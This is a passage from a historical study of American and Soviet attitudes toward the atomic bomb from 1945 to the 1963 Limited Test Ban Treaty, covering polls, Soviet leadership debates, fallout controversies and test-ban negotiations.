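The fullest early study came in 1946, when the Social Science Research Council and Cornell University arranged surveys in June and August, before and after the Bikini tests. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) contains the polls and a set of longer interviews. Eberhart (1947), who worked on the interviews, reported that 98 percent of people had heard of the bomb, half were not at all worried about it, and a quarter admitted to being worried.

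Only one in seven of the unworried said there was no real threat, for instance because America alone had the bomb. The rest mostly said that worrying was useless, that they were too busy, or that the government would deal with it. One respondent, who was earning a dollar a bushel picking apples, said of the bomb, "Let it come." Another compared living with it to living in earthquake country, where lying awake would do no good.

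Eberhart's findings also make the low support for United Nations control harder to interpret. A third of the people could not say, even in general terms, what the United Nations was for. Those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it the bomb, but most thought this meant giving the secret to foreign countries, so they had not necessarily rejected anything like the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. The public's distrust of Russia was clearer. Most people believed they could not depend on Russia to be friendly, and hardly anyone was consistently favorable to it.

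Graham's figures show this distrust grew in steps. During most of the war, the share of Americans who expected Russia to cooperate with the United States averaged in the high 40s percent. It fell to the mid-30s between October 1945 and December 1946 and to the low 20s between 1947 and 1949. By October 1947, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, about 60 percent thought Russia was already making atomic bombs in quantity, nearly two years before it tested one.

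Even so, more Americans supported than opposed negotiating over the bomb in every year up to 1950, although by October 1947 fewer than 15 percent thought the chances of success were good. When Truman announced the Soviet test in September 1949, support for negotiations rose above 60 percent. NORC then found slightly more people in favor of sharing the secret than against it, the only such result in Graham's collection. The Soviet bomb gave Americans a reason to fear Moscow, but it also left them with less of a secret to protect and more reason to want an agreement. By June 1950, support for talks had fallen to a smaller majority.

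### Testing, fallout and the freeze

The same pattern appeared in the debate over nuclear tests. In 1957 Gallup asked whether the United States should stop testing if all other nations, including Russia, did so, and 63 percent said yes. By September 1963, Harris polls put support for the test ban treaty at about 80 percent. Yet in another national poll from the test-ban years, 82 percent approved of American tests if the Russians resumed testing. The most common reason, which 45 percent of the public gave, was to stay ahead of Russia. Only 4 percent opposed such tests because of the danger to health.

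These answers are compatible, because a mutual ban both reduced fallout and held back the Soviet Union. But they suggest that most people did not fear radiation enough to support the United States ending its tests alone. Someone who thought the tests themselves were the main danger would have had reason to oppose American tests whatever the Soviet Union did.

In the early 1980s, polls usually found that more than 70 percent of Americans favored a freeze, under which both superpowers would stop building and deploying nuclear weapons. Support dropped below half when interviewers added that the freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead. *Public mood*, a 1984 *Foreign Affairs* analysis of surveys, found that most Americans opposed communism but did not want to deal assertively with the Soviets, and that they seemed ready for more far-reaching arms control. These opinions, which the article called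 contradictory, seem more consistent if people feared a war with the Soviet Union partly because they distrusted its government.

### Why did so few people call nuclear war a leading problem?

Americans took nuclear war seriously when an interviewer raised it, but few brought it up themselves. Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick examined this gap in *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (1986). It already existed in 1945, when 59 percent saw a real danger of atomic attack within 25 years but only 2 percent named control of the bomb as the country's most important problem. In Gallup's January 1986 survey, 11 percent named nuclear war and the arms race, while 18 percent named unemployment and fear of recession, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

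One reason is that nuclear war did not seem close. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed four decades of evidence and found that people generally thought nuclear war fairly unlikely, and that their beliefs about it had changed little. Even to people who thought it would be terrible, it may have seemed remote compared with losing a job.

The other reason is that people had more immediate concerns and saw little they could do about the bomb, as the apple picker and others had explained in 1946. A crisis could change this for a while. Smith reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* that the share naming foreign affairs as the top problem rose from 35 percent in August 1962 to 72 percent in November. By September 1963, only 3 percent named Cuba. Publicity raised concern less reliably. Powell found that the expectation of nuclear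 war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, reached a huge audience in November 1983.

The standard question also steers people toward the present, because it asks for the most important problem facing the country now. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick later found that respondents rarely mentioned global warming or the environment in answer to this question, but named them most often when asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody acted. A low score on the standard question is therefore weak evidence that people did not fear nuclear war, and better evidence that politicians felt little pressure to act on it in an ordinary year.

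### Did opinion lead policy or follow it?

Graham makes the strongest case that public opinion led policy, based on Truman's commitment to international control in late 1945. The Joint Chiefs, Groves and most of the cabinet opposed Stimson's proposal to approach Moscow. Truman still told Congress on October 3 that he would open talks with Britain and Canada, which led to the three countries' joint declaration in November. Graham credits American opinion and letters from the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, who was under public pressure himself. Graham also found a confidential survey in which at least 70 percent of respondents supported negotiations. NORC had run it for the State Department within 24 hours, at Byrnes's personal request.

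The dates weaken this evidence. NORC ran the survey in December, so it may have encouraged Byrnes around the time of his trip to Moscow, but it cannot have caused a commitment Truman had made weeks earlier. In September, Gallup had found 73 percent in favor of keeping the secret, which does not suggest public demand for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that domestic pressure forced Truman to commit before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Much of that pressure probably came from people who spoke up, such as scientists and editors, rather than from the majority in the polls.

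Public opinion had a clearer effect on what Truman would not consider. The cabinet discussed polls on the atomic secret at its meeting on Stimson's proposal, and Truman later wrote that turning the bomb over to Russia was "not a matter for discussion". His eventual policy suited both majorities, since the United States negotiated while keeping the secret.

The spy stories of February 1946, which raised support for military control of atomic energy, are the best example of public opinion following officials. If Groves was their source, an official helped create the public pressure on Congress. But large majorities had opposed sharing the atomic secret since August 1945, and Graham found no great change in this through October 1946. The stories gave people who already wanted secrecy a reason to support military control as the way to enforce it.

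Baruch used public opinion more patiently. When one of his advisers suggested to Gromyko that they end the talks, Baruch told the adviser that they had to continue "until the people generally come to the opinion we have". He followed the polls closely, and once they showed more support for building bombs and more criticism of the Soviet Union, he got permission to bring the talks to a vote. It is hard to say how much he influenced public opinion, because confidence in Soviet cooperation had been falling since the end of the war.

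In 1949 officials seem to have responded to an opinion the public did not hold. Graham writes that they expected the Soviet test to cause hysteria, and that this expectation was a major reason for enlarging the stockpile and building the hydrogen bomb. He probably overstates the effect, since Strauss, McMahon and the Joint Chiefs gave Truman military reasons that did not depend on public panic. But he is right that the polls showed no hysteria and that support for negotiations had risen. He thinks officials misjudged the public because leaders usually mistake the views of the politically active, fewer than one American in ten, for those of everyone else.

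## What did Soviet leaders take the threat to be?

Stalin saw the American monopoly on the bomb as the danger and a Soviet bomb as the remedy. His view nearly reversed the Soviet-threat framing, since it treated the United States as the threat and the Soviet state as the thing to protect. A year after Stalin died, the head of the Soviet government publicly warned that a new world war would end civilization, but his colleagues made him retract the warning.

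There is much less evidence on the Soviet side than on the American, and no polls record what Soviet citizens feared. Historians can follow Truman's hydrogen bomb decision through minutes, letters and rival drafts, but David Holloway had to rely heavily on memoirs for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the first full history of the Soviet program. In the Cold War International History Project Bulletin's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994), he explained that the memoirists had censored themselves. One 1988 volume about Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, never mentions Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran it. The most important archive was still closed, and Holloway found Stalin's last four years the most obscure. Russia had released far more by 2018, when Holloway said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* that he thought the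 new material would change some things in his book but not the basic story.

### Stalin and the American monopoly

The resources Stalin committed to the bomb are better evidence of his view than his speeches. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a crash program, which internal documents called "Problem Number One", even though the Soviet Union had just lost some 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working on it, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

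On January 25, 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest path, according to Kurchatov's notes of the meeting, which the Cold War International History Project Bulletin printed in translation. Stalin also wanted the scientists to have country houses and cars. Only a month earlier, he had agreed to create the UN commission on atomic energy. He therefore committed himself to a Soviet bomb before Baruch or Gromyko had presented a plan.

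In September 1946 Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. He conceded that a monopoly on the bomb was a threat, but said that it would not last and that the use of the bomb would be banned. Dismissing the bomb was useful to a country that did not have one, but it is hard to reconcile with the size of Stalin's atomic program. His remark about the monopoly is more consistent with his effort to build a bomb. Soviet officials were still using the same reasoning in July 1953, when Avraami Zavenyagin, a senior manager of the program, told the Central Committee that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would end a "second monopoly of the Americans".

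Communist doctrine made it harder for Soviet leaders to see the bomb itself as the danger. Marxist-Leninists held that capitalist powers would inevitably go to war. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) reports that Stalin expected the great powers to recover for fifteen or twenty years and then "have another go at it". Shortly before his death, he still wrote that war would remain inevitable until imperialism was destroyed. If war was coming whatever anyone did about the bomb, it made sense to arm for it.

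Fear of the United States would probably have been reason enough to build the bomb, but security may not have been the only motive. Zatsepina (2020), in *Competition, Masculinities, and Peacekeeping*, connects the bomb to an older Soviet ambition to "catch up and overtake" the capitalist countries. In 1931 Stalin listed the powers that had beaten old Russia, from the Mongols to the Japanese, and blamed each defeat on backwardness. An American monopoly on the bomb threatened to put Russia behind again just after its greatest victory. Zatsepina studies how leaders talked and does not claim to establish why they acted, so her work better explains how they justified the bomb than why they wanted it.

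### The Stockholm Appeal

Abroad, the Soviet government supported a campaign conducted in the name of all mankind. In March 1950 the World Committee in Defense of Peace, a Soviet-backed body soon renamed the World Peace Council, met in Stockholm and issued an appeal for signatures. The committee's president, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a Nobel Prize-winning French physicist and a member of the French Communist Party. According to Progressive Geographies' *The Stockholm Appeal against Atomic Weapons* (2026), he lost his post on France's atomic energy commission soon after the appeal because of his politics.

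The appeal called for an absolute ban on atomic weapons, enforced by strict international control. It declared that any government that used the bomb first would be committing a crime against humanity, a phrase from Gromyko's 1946 draft treaty.

The rule against first use would have restricted the United States far more than the Soviet Union. American planners relied on atomic bombs to stop the Red Army if it invaded Western Europe. The appeal did not mention armies, and the Soviet Union had few bombs to give up, having tested its first only months before. Vuori observes that claims on behalf of humanity often conceal their "author", which lends moral authority to narrower interests. On the American petition form, the Campaign Committee for the World Peace Appeal did not mention Moscow but quoted the UN secretary-general's blessing on everyone who worked for peace. One surviving copy has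 the handwritten names of Einstein and Henry Wallace, Roosevelt's former vice president.

The organizers of the Stockholm Appeal claimed enormous support. Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal*, a sympathetic account, gives 273,470,566 signatures, while the Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*, from a Polish state body, repeats an estimate of about 500 million. Neither figure is a good measure of opinion. *Peoples of the USSR stand up for peace* (1951), in the government newspaper Izvestia, boasts that the Soviet peoples signed "unanimously", which suggests that refusing was dangerous. Signatures from France or Italy are better evidence of opinion, because people there could refuse.

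Those who signed sincerely were making a defensible request. Kennan had privately recommended in January that the United States promise not to use atomic weapons first. But after the appeal, anyone who said this in public could be accused of repeating Soviet propaganda. The Korean War began in June, and in July Acheson called the petition a propaganda trick. In February 1951 a federal grand jury indicted W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black scholar and civil rights leader, for failing to register as a foreign agent, because he chaired a group that circulated the petition. The judge acquitted him that November. The British government refused entry to so many delegates to a peace congress in Sheffield that the organizers moved it to Warsaw.

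This suspicion was older than the appeal, since loyalty investigations of American scientists had started years earlier. But after the appeal, critics of the peace movement could point to a real Soviet-backed campaign that used almost the same words as the atomic scientists, which they could not have done in 1946.

Independent groups responded by staying out of the campaign. In the United States, the pacifist Fellowship of Reconciliation and the United World Federalists would not join. Bohr declined to sign, explaining that he could not support an appeal that did not demand access to information about conditions in every country. He had been urging such openness on governments since 1944.

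### Malenkov's warning

Georgy Malenkov, who succeeded Stalin as head of the government, learned more about the hydrogen bomb than Soviet newspaper readers could. In the spring of 1953, officials translated "How Hellish is the H-bomb?", a magazine article by a *New York Times* science correspondent, stamped it top secret and sent it to 23 leaders, Malenkov first among them. Craig and Radchenko found that in July he ordered a study of how to protect the population, and that he received a report on the destruction caused by that August's thermonuclear test.

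On March 12, 1954, eleven days after the American test at Bikini, Malenkov said in an election speech that a new world war with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". TIME's *THE COLD WAR* remarked that this was new to Russians, whose leaders had always told them that a war would destroy only capitalism. In a speech the same day, Anastas Mikoyan, another Soviet leader, repeated the usual position that Soviet nuclear weapons deterred aggressors and kept the peace.

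Four leading nuclear scientists, including Kurchatov, went further in a draft article that reached Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, on April 1. They wrote that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible over the whole globe, and they called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. In the Cold War International History Project Bulletin, Yuri Smirnov, a veteran of the Soviet program, and the historian Vladislav Zubok call this "in essence, a pacifist position". They suspect that Malenkov already knew the gist when he spoke. That is possible, but he cannot have read the finished version, because it mentions a second American test on March 27, after his speech. The reports he had received in 1953 were also alarming enough to explain what he said.

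According to Khrushchev's son Sergei, Khrushchev telephoned Kurchatov, who told him that the article understated the danger. The article was never published. Khrushchev and Molotov attacked Malenkov at a Central Committee meeting, and in April he said publicly that Soviet forces would crush any atomic aggressor "by the same weapons" and that the capitalist system would collapse.

Even after this retraction, Molotov called the warning "a very dangerous theoretical error" at the Central Committee meeting of January 31, 1955. The Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955) records his complaint that others had picked up the same "gibberish", including the Italian communist leader Palmiro Togliatti and Joliot-Curie. Joliot-Curie was president of the campaign against the bomb that the Soviet leaders sponsored in the name of humanity, yet they objected when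 he said that the bomb might destroy humanity. They had hesitated to print his statement and did so only to spare him embarrassment.

Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everybody was going to die, and suggested handing out coffins instead. The Central Committee objected on more practical grounds. Its decree, which Khrushchev read aloud in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955), said that talk of the end of civilization would make people passive and help enemies who hoped to intimidate them with "atomic blackmail". The American Joint Chiefs had expected fear to weaken democracies and leave police states unaffected, but Soviet leaders evidently thought it could weaken their own police state too.

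Malenkov told the meeting that he completely agreed with the decree. He lost the premiership, became minister of electric power stations and kept his seat in the Presidium, the party's ruling committee.

Malenkov's warning that nuclear war would destroy civilization was only one reason for his fall. The decree also blamed him for his ties to Beria, bad harvests, indecision and a willingness to give up East Germany. It accused him of putting consumer goods ahead of heavy industry, which Khrushchev defended as the source of the country's hydrogen and atomic weapons. The dispute over industry was connected to the one over nuclear war, because a government that thought nobody could survive such a war would find it harder to justify putting steel and weapons ahead of consumer goods.

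Smirnov and Zubok leave open whether Khrushchev attacked the warning out of conviction or ambition. Ambition seems more likely, since he had heard the same warning from Kurchatov ten months earlier. Molotov probably meant what he said, because in 1957 he was still talking of "postponement" of war as well as its prevention. Whatever their motives, Malenkov had publicly framed the bomb as the threat, but he needed the other party leaders to agree, and they rejected the framing. He had no scientists' movement, free newspapers or contested elections through which to appeal to the public instead.

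### How Khrushchev came to agree

Within a year, the men who had condemned Malenkov were saying almost the same thing he had. Most of the statements that show this come from Craig and Radchenko's archival research.

| Date | Speaker or document | What a nuclear war would do |
|---|---|---|
| February 1955 | Khrushchev, to party members | End capitalism and expand Soviet borders |
| March 1955 | Kliment Voroshilov, the head of state | Not end civilization, which was a fairy tale |
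| July 1955 | Soviet memorandum before the Geneva summit | Destroy the countries that took part; leaders cut a reference to the Soviet Union |
| December 1955 | Draft of a treaty proposal to Washington | Put the people of all countries in similar danger |
| January 1956 | Voroshilov | "We'll all die in a few generations" |
| February 1956 | Khrushchev, to the Twentieth Party Congress | Cause such destruction that war was unthinkable |

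On November 22, 1955, the Soviet Union tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, at reduced power because the designers feared doing too much damage. Craig and Radchenko think the test both excited and horrified the leaders. Malenkov's political defeat also made it easier for Khrushchev to adopt Malenkov's view, because doing so would no longer strengthen a rival.

Khrushchev presented the idea in a way the party could accept. Malenkov had seemed to say that history might end in a common grave, whereas Khrushchev told the congress that war was no longer inevitable because the socialist countries had become strong enough to prevent it, so the two systems could live in "peaceful coexistence". Even Molotov raised no objection when the Presidium discussed this. Smirnov and Zubok describe how Khrushchev's ally Mikoyan used the nuclear danger against Molotov at a Central Committee meeting in June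 1957. Mikoyan said that war or peace now depended on the biggest powers with the hydrogen bomb, and accused Molotov's group of wanting to reverse the policy of relaxing international tension.

The new doctrine reached the third degree on this reference's scale because it was official policy, but it required the Soviet Union to give up little. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb* counts sixteen Soviet nuclear tests between August 1953 and the end of 1955, compared with three in Stalin's lifetime. Khrushchev threatened Britain and France with missiles over Suez in 1956, and in 1961 his scientists exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever tested. In 1958 he personally approved articles by Sakharov on the harm from fallout, though they also served Soviet diplomacy in the test ban talks. Craig and Radchenko argue that, despite his bluster, he was determined never to fight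 a nuclear war. That is persuasive, but a leader can be determined to avoid nuclear war and still keep all his nuclear weapons. Zatsepina finds that Soviet leaders' language about nuclear weapons did not make real disarmament possible until Mikhail Gorbachev, in the 1980s.

### China's answer

China's leaders publicly refused to be frightened by the bomb. In 1946 Mao Zedong called it a paper tiger that American reactionaries used to scare people. In Moscow in November 1957, he told other communist leaders that even if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, and the whole world would become socialist. Khrushchev had said something similar to his own party in February 1955.

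Mao's government was also trying to build the bomb. The Soviet Union had promised to help but withdrew its offer of a sample weapon in 1959. When it agreed to a test ban with the United States and Britain in 1963, China called the treaty a fraud. China was then in roughly the position the Soviet Union had been in under Stalin. It had no bomb, and an agreement among the countries that did would have made it harder to get one. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first, and proposed a world conference to abolish them.

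The Soviet party answered the Chinese in an open letter in July 1963, just before test-ban negotiators met in Moscow. It wrote that an atomic bomb kills everyone within its reach, whatever their class. Georgy Malenkov had lost his post as Soviet premier in 1955 partly for implying the same thing.

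## Why did the weapon win acceptance as a threat in the test-ban years?

Before 1954, people who said the bomb endangered everyone were talking about a future war, and officials could answer that American bombs would prevent it. They had more trouble answering complaints about fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion scatters downwind. Fallout harmed people in peacetime without any action by an enemy, and those harmed included citizens of the country doing the testing. A larger arsenal gave no protection, because developing its weapons required more tests. Fallout put a test ban on the agenda, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on one only when they settled for a ban that needed no inspectors and let them keep developing weapons.

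### The Bravo test

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under a United Nations trusteeship. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The device stood on an islet, so the fireball sucked up pulverized coral, which came down as radioactive ash. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton bomb of 1961 caused much less fallout because its fireball never touched the ground.

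Debris from the Bravo test fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum. American forces evacuated 236 islanders, but took two days to reach the people of Rongelap and Utirik. The National Cancer Institute later estimated, according to the National Security Archive, that fallout might account for up to 1.6 percent of all cancers among Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970, and for 55 percent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

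The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat 14 miles outside the danger area the US Navy had declared. Its 23 crewmen received about 290 roentgens each, when the Atomic Energy Commission's limit for its own staff was 3.9. The boat reached port on March 14, and Japanese newspapers soon reported what had happened. One crewman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of liver disease that the radiation may have made worse.

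Some American officials suspected communist involvement in the affair. The embassy in Tokyo asked the Japanese government about the crew's politics, including whether they listened to communist radio stations or had communist relatives. The Foreign Ministry found no such connections.

Secrecy had helped Groves greatly in the 1940s, but it did little to hide what was in fallout. American specialists refused to tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained, but Japan had no atomic secrecy law, and its scientists analyzed the ash themselves. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, used Japanese data to work out that most of Bravo's energy came from splitting uranium, which explained why it produced so much radioactive fallout. Anyone with the right instruments could now gather evidence about the weapon without a security clearance.

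Protests followed quickly. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests, and in Japan a petition against hydrogen bombs gathered more than 30 million signatures by the following summer. The Marshall Islanders asked the United Nations to stop the tests near their homes. The United States called their suggestions "eminently reasonable" but defended the tests as serving peace and security. On April 30, the Joint Chiefs advised against a moratorium. They believed the United States was ahead in nuclear technology and that Moscow would use a pause to catch up, then break the agreement.

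### Strontium in milk and teeth

For most people the exposure was far smaller than on Rongelap, and came through food. Strontium-90, a product of fission, behaves in the body much like calcium. It falls on grass, passes through cows into milk and settles in growing bones. It loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years.

In 1957 J. Laurence Kulp and colleagues at Columbia University reported in the journal *Science* that human bones worldwide contained an average of 0.12 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. This was about a ten-thousandth of the limit for radiation workers, although children's bones held more than adults'. People could find the result reassuring because the level was so low, or alarming because everyone now carried some strontium-90.

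The following year, a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. Because these teeth form around the time of birth, the strontium in each one indicates how much the mother and infant were absorbing at that time. Volunteers collected about 320,000 teeth by 1970. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published the first results in 1961. They showed strontium rising in children born through the early 1950s. Later analysis found about fifty times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. That comparison came too late to affect the treaty, but thousands of families had already taken part in the collection.

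The committee also studied fallout from the Nevada test site. In August 1963 it estimated that about 3,000 children, mostly in the mountain West, had received excessive doses, which would give 10 to 12 of them thyroid cancer. Senator Frank Church of Idaho, one of the affected states, described these findings during the treaty debate, according to the Congressional Record (1963). He added that the committee had found hazardous fallout as far away as Troy, New York. In these cases the American government's own tests endangered its citizens.

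### How harmful was fallout?

Strauss and Teller answered that the doses were too small to matter. In February 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss chaired, reported that the average American had received about as much radiation from all tests to date as from one chest X-ray. Teller and a colleague, Albert Latter, wrote in *Life* magazine in 1958 that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. Teller also told Eisenhower that further tests could produce a "clean" bomb with little fallout, and that a ban would therefore prevent an improvement its supporters should want.

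Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate, replied that a tiny risk causes many deaths when it applies to everyone. If fallout gave each person a one in 100,000 chance of dying, for instance, it would kill 30,000 people in a world of three billion. Early in 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and the total later passed 11,000.

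The two sides disagreed partly about biology. Pauling assumed that even the smallest dose did some harm, while Teller doubted it. Most radiation authorities now make Pauling's assumption when setting safety rules, although nobody can tell which individual deaths fallout caused. The averages that Strauss and Teller used were a poor guide to the risk for children who drank local milk downwind of Nevada. But Strauss and Teller were right that, for most people, fallout added much less risk than many ordinary hazards did.

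Defenders of testing were less able to answer the objection that people had not consented to the risk. Smokers choose their own risk, but people in India or Sweden had no say in American and Soviet tests. Kennedy later took this view, saying that fallout was "not a natural health hazard" and "not a statistical issue". Even people who accept the lowest estimates of harm can object to a government imposing it on other countries.

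### From the survival of mankind to a ban on tests

The most famous appeal after Bravo went much further than an end to testing and asked governments to renounce war itself. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, released this manifesto on July 9, 1955. It told readers to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest." Einstein had signed it days before his death, and nine other scientists also signed, including the communist Joliot-Curie. In the late 1940s Russell had argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control, but by 1955 he thought that no side could win a war with hydrogen bombs.

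*Reclaiming nuclear politics?* (Van Munster and Sylvest, 2014) places Russell among several thinkers who concluded from the hydrogen bomb that national security no longer made sense on its own terms. Another, the philosopher Günther Anders, wrote in 1956 that "Mankind as a whole is exterminable". This was the fullest version of the bomb-as-threat framing, and no nuclear power acted on it. The practical legacy of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto was the Pugwash conferences, which began in July 1957 when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War and elsewhere met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The conferences gave American and Soviet scientists a place to discuss technical problems, including how to detect secret tests.

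The American campaign concentrated on fallout. Parents could support it without changing their views about communism. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, in 1957. SANE bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that November, and within a year it had about 130 chapters and 25,000 members. In 1962 another advertisement showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock looking worriedly at a small child.

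Opponents still tried to connect the cause with Moscow. In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests, and the Soviet premier hurt him by publicly endorsing the idea shortly before the election. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that Pauling name the people who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused. The same year, SANE barred communists in response to accusations of communist infiltration, and lost some members as a result. These attacks did damage, but less than the attacks on the Stockholm Appeal had done, because there was strontium in American milk whatever the petitioners' ties to Moscow.

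Eisenhower endorsed a test ban in 1957. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), he had doubts about the costly arms race and was responding to public concern about health. He first made the ban conditional on international inspections and a halt to the production of bomb material, which Moscow was sure to refuse. In August 1958 he offered to suspend testing for a year and hold talks, and that autumn the three nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years.

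### Why underground tests were the obstacle

A country can detect a foreign explosion in the air from outside the tester's borders by collecting debris with aircraft and recording pressure waves. A well-sealed underground explosion leaves no debris in the air. It shakes the ground, but so does an earthquake. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others, so seismologists can distinguish them by comparing the first movement on many instruments. When a tremor is weak or far away, background noise hides that first movement, making the two hard to tell apart.

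In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West agreed in Geneva that a network of about 170 land stations, with some ships, could detect tests down to about five kilotons. New data from underground tests in Nevada soon suggested to American scientists that this was too optimistic, and Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Digging such a cavity in secret would have been very difficult, but opponents of a ban could now point to a way to cheat.

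The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of tremors that might have been nuclear tests. It and the Soviet Union argued for years over how many visits to allow annually. Washington asked for 20 in 1960 and had dropped to seven by February 1963, while Moscow would accept only two or three. Khrushchev believed that American negotiators had privately told him three would be enough, and he felt cheated when Kennedy asked for more.

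The choice between three and seven inspection visits a year mattered less for detection than one might expect from the argument over it. If there were 50 doubtful tremors in a year, three visits would cover 6 percent of them and seven would cover 14 percent. Either number might deter a government that feared being caught, though some cheating could still go undetected. The dispute was about trust. American officials doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty with only three visits, and Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies.

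Leaving out underground tests removed this problem. In 1959 Church proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, and Eisenhower offered one. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made the same offer in September 1961, just after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Khrushchev rejected both offers and insisted on a ban on all tests.

A partial test ban worked much like the "red light" that the American consultants had designed in 1946, because any explosion in the air would be a violation whatever its purpose. The consultants' plan had required an international authority inside the Soviet Union, but foreigners could detect such an explosion from outside, so the ban did not require Moscow to let anyone in.

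### What did the missile crisis change?

Before the crisis of October 1962, both Khrushchev and Kennedy had said that nuclear war would be a common disaster. Khrushchev told his party so in 1956. Kennedy told the United Nations in September 1961 that "the weapons of war must be abolished before they abolish us", but he resumed American atmospheric testing seven months later. The four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

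Kennedy and Khrushchev's letters during and after the Cuban missile crisis show a new interest in dealing with each other directly. On October 26, 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they were pulling on a rope with the "knot of war" tied in it, and that the harder they pulled, the tighter the knot would become. Two days later Kennedy replied that they should give priority to a test ban and to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. On December 19 Khrushchev wrote that it was time to end nuclear tests for good, and offered two or three inspections a year. He also proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, an idea that American and Soviet scientists had worked out at a Pugwash meeting that September.

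The talks stalled again that winter over the number of visits, so the crisis alone did not produce a treaty. Cousins, who carried messages between the two leaders, urged Kennedy to make a new approach in public. On June 10, in his *American University Commencement Address* (1963), Kennedy asked Americans to reexamine their own attitude toward the Soviet Union and warned them against seeing "only a distorted and desperate view of the other side". He described both countries as caught in a cycle of suspicion and said they would be the main targets in any war.

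In the same speech he called the communist drive to impose a system on others "the primary cause of world tension today". He kept the Soviet-threat framing but no longer treated Soviet hostility as a reason to put off an agreement. He also promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric testing, a real but easily reversible limit on American policy. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full.

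On July 2 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban. When the negotiators met in Moscow on July 15, he ruled out even one inspection, and they finished the limited treaty in ten days.

The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to settle, but other things had also changed since 1961. Both sides had completed large series of atmospheric tests, and Moscow's quarrel with China had become public. Khrushchev therefore had less to lose from a ban and less reason to avoid offending China. Church offered another explanation for Soviet acceptance, telling the Senate that Kennedy's firmness over Cuba had shown Khrushchev he could not win by nuclear threats. The crisis could thus support either framing, since it gave some people a reason to fear the bomb and persuaded others that American nuclear strength worked.

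### Selling the treaty to the Senate

Kennedy used both framings to win the Senate's approval. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he said that the treaty would curb atmospheric pollution, but also that it did "not halt American nuclear progress" and that the United States had more experience with underground testing than anyone else. The treaty prohibited "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police", and any party could withdraw on three months' notice.

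Church devoted much of his speech to fallout and nuclear war, but he insisted that "no element of trust is involved in this treaty". He compared the two countries to gunmen facing each other on a log over a chasm, each of whom could safely take one step back if the other did too. His argument worked for senators who saw the Soviet government as a dangerous enemy, because it depended only on the Soviets wanting to survive.

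The opponents thought the treaty would leave the United States weaker. Teller told senators that it would hold back work on missile defense, and a subcommittee under Senator John Stennis concluded that it would bring serious military disadvantages. The Joint Chiefs gave their support only in return for safeguards. Kennedy repeated and extended these in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), which promised among other things:

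- a vigorous program of underground tests, with the money and staff it needed;
- readiness to resume atmospheric testing at once if the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
- better equipment for detecting violations;
- strong weapons laboratories, and forces able to destroy an aggressor even after a surprise attack.

He also assured senators that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. William Fulbright, who managed the debate for the administration, said more bluntly, "It is not a ban-the-bomb treaty," according to the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a copy of part of the debate.

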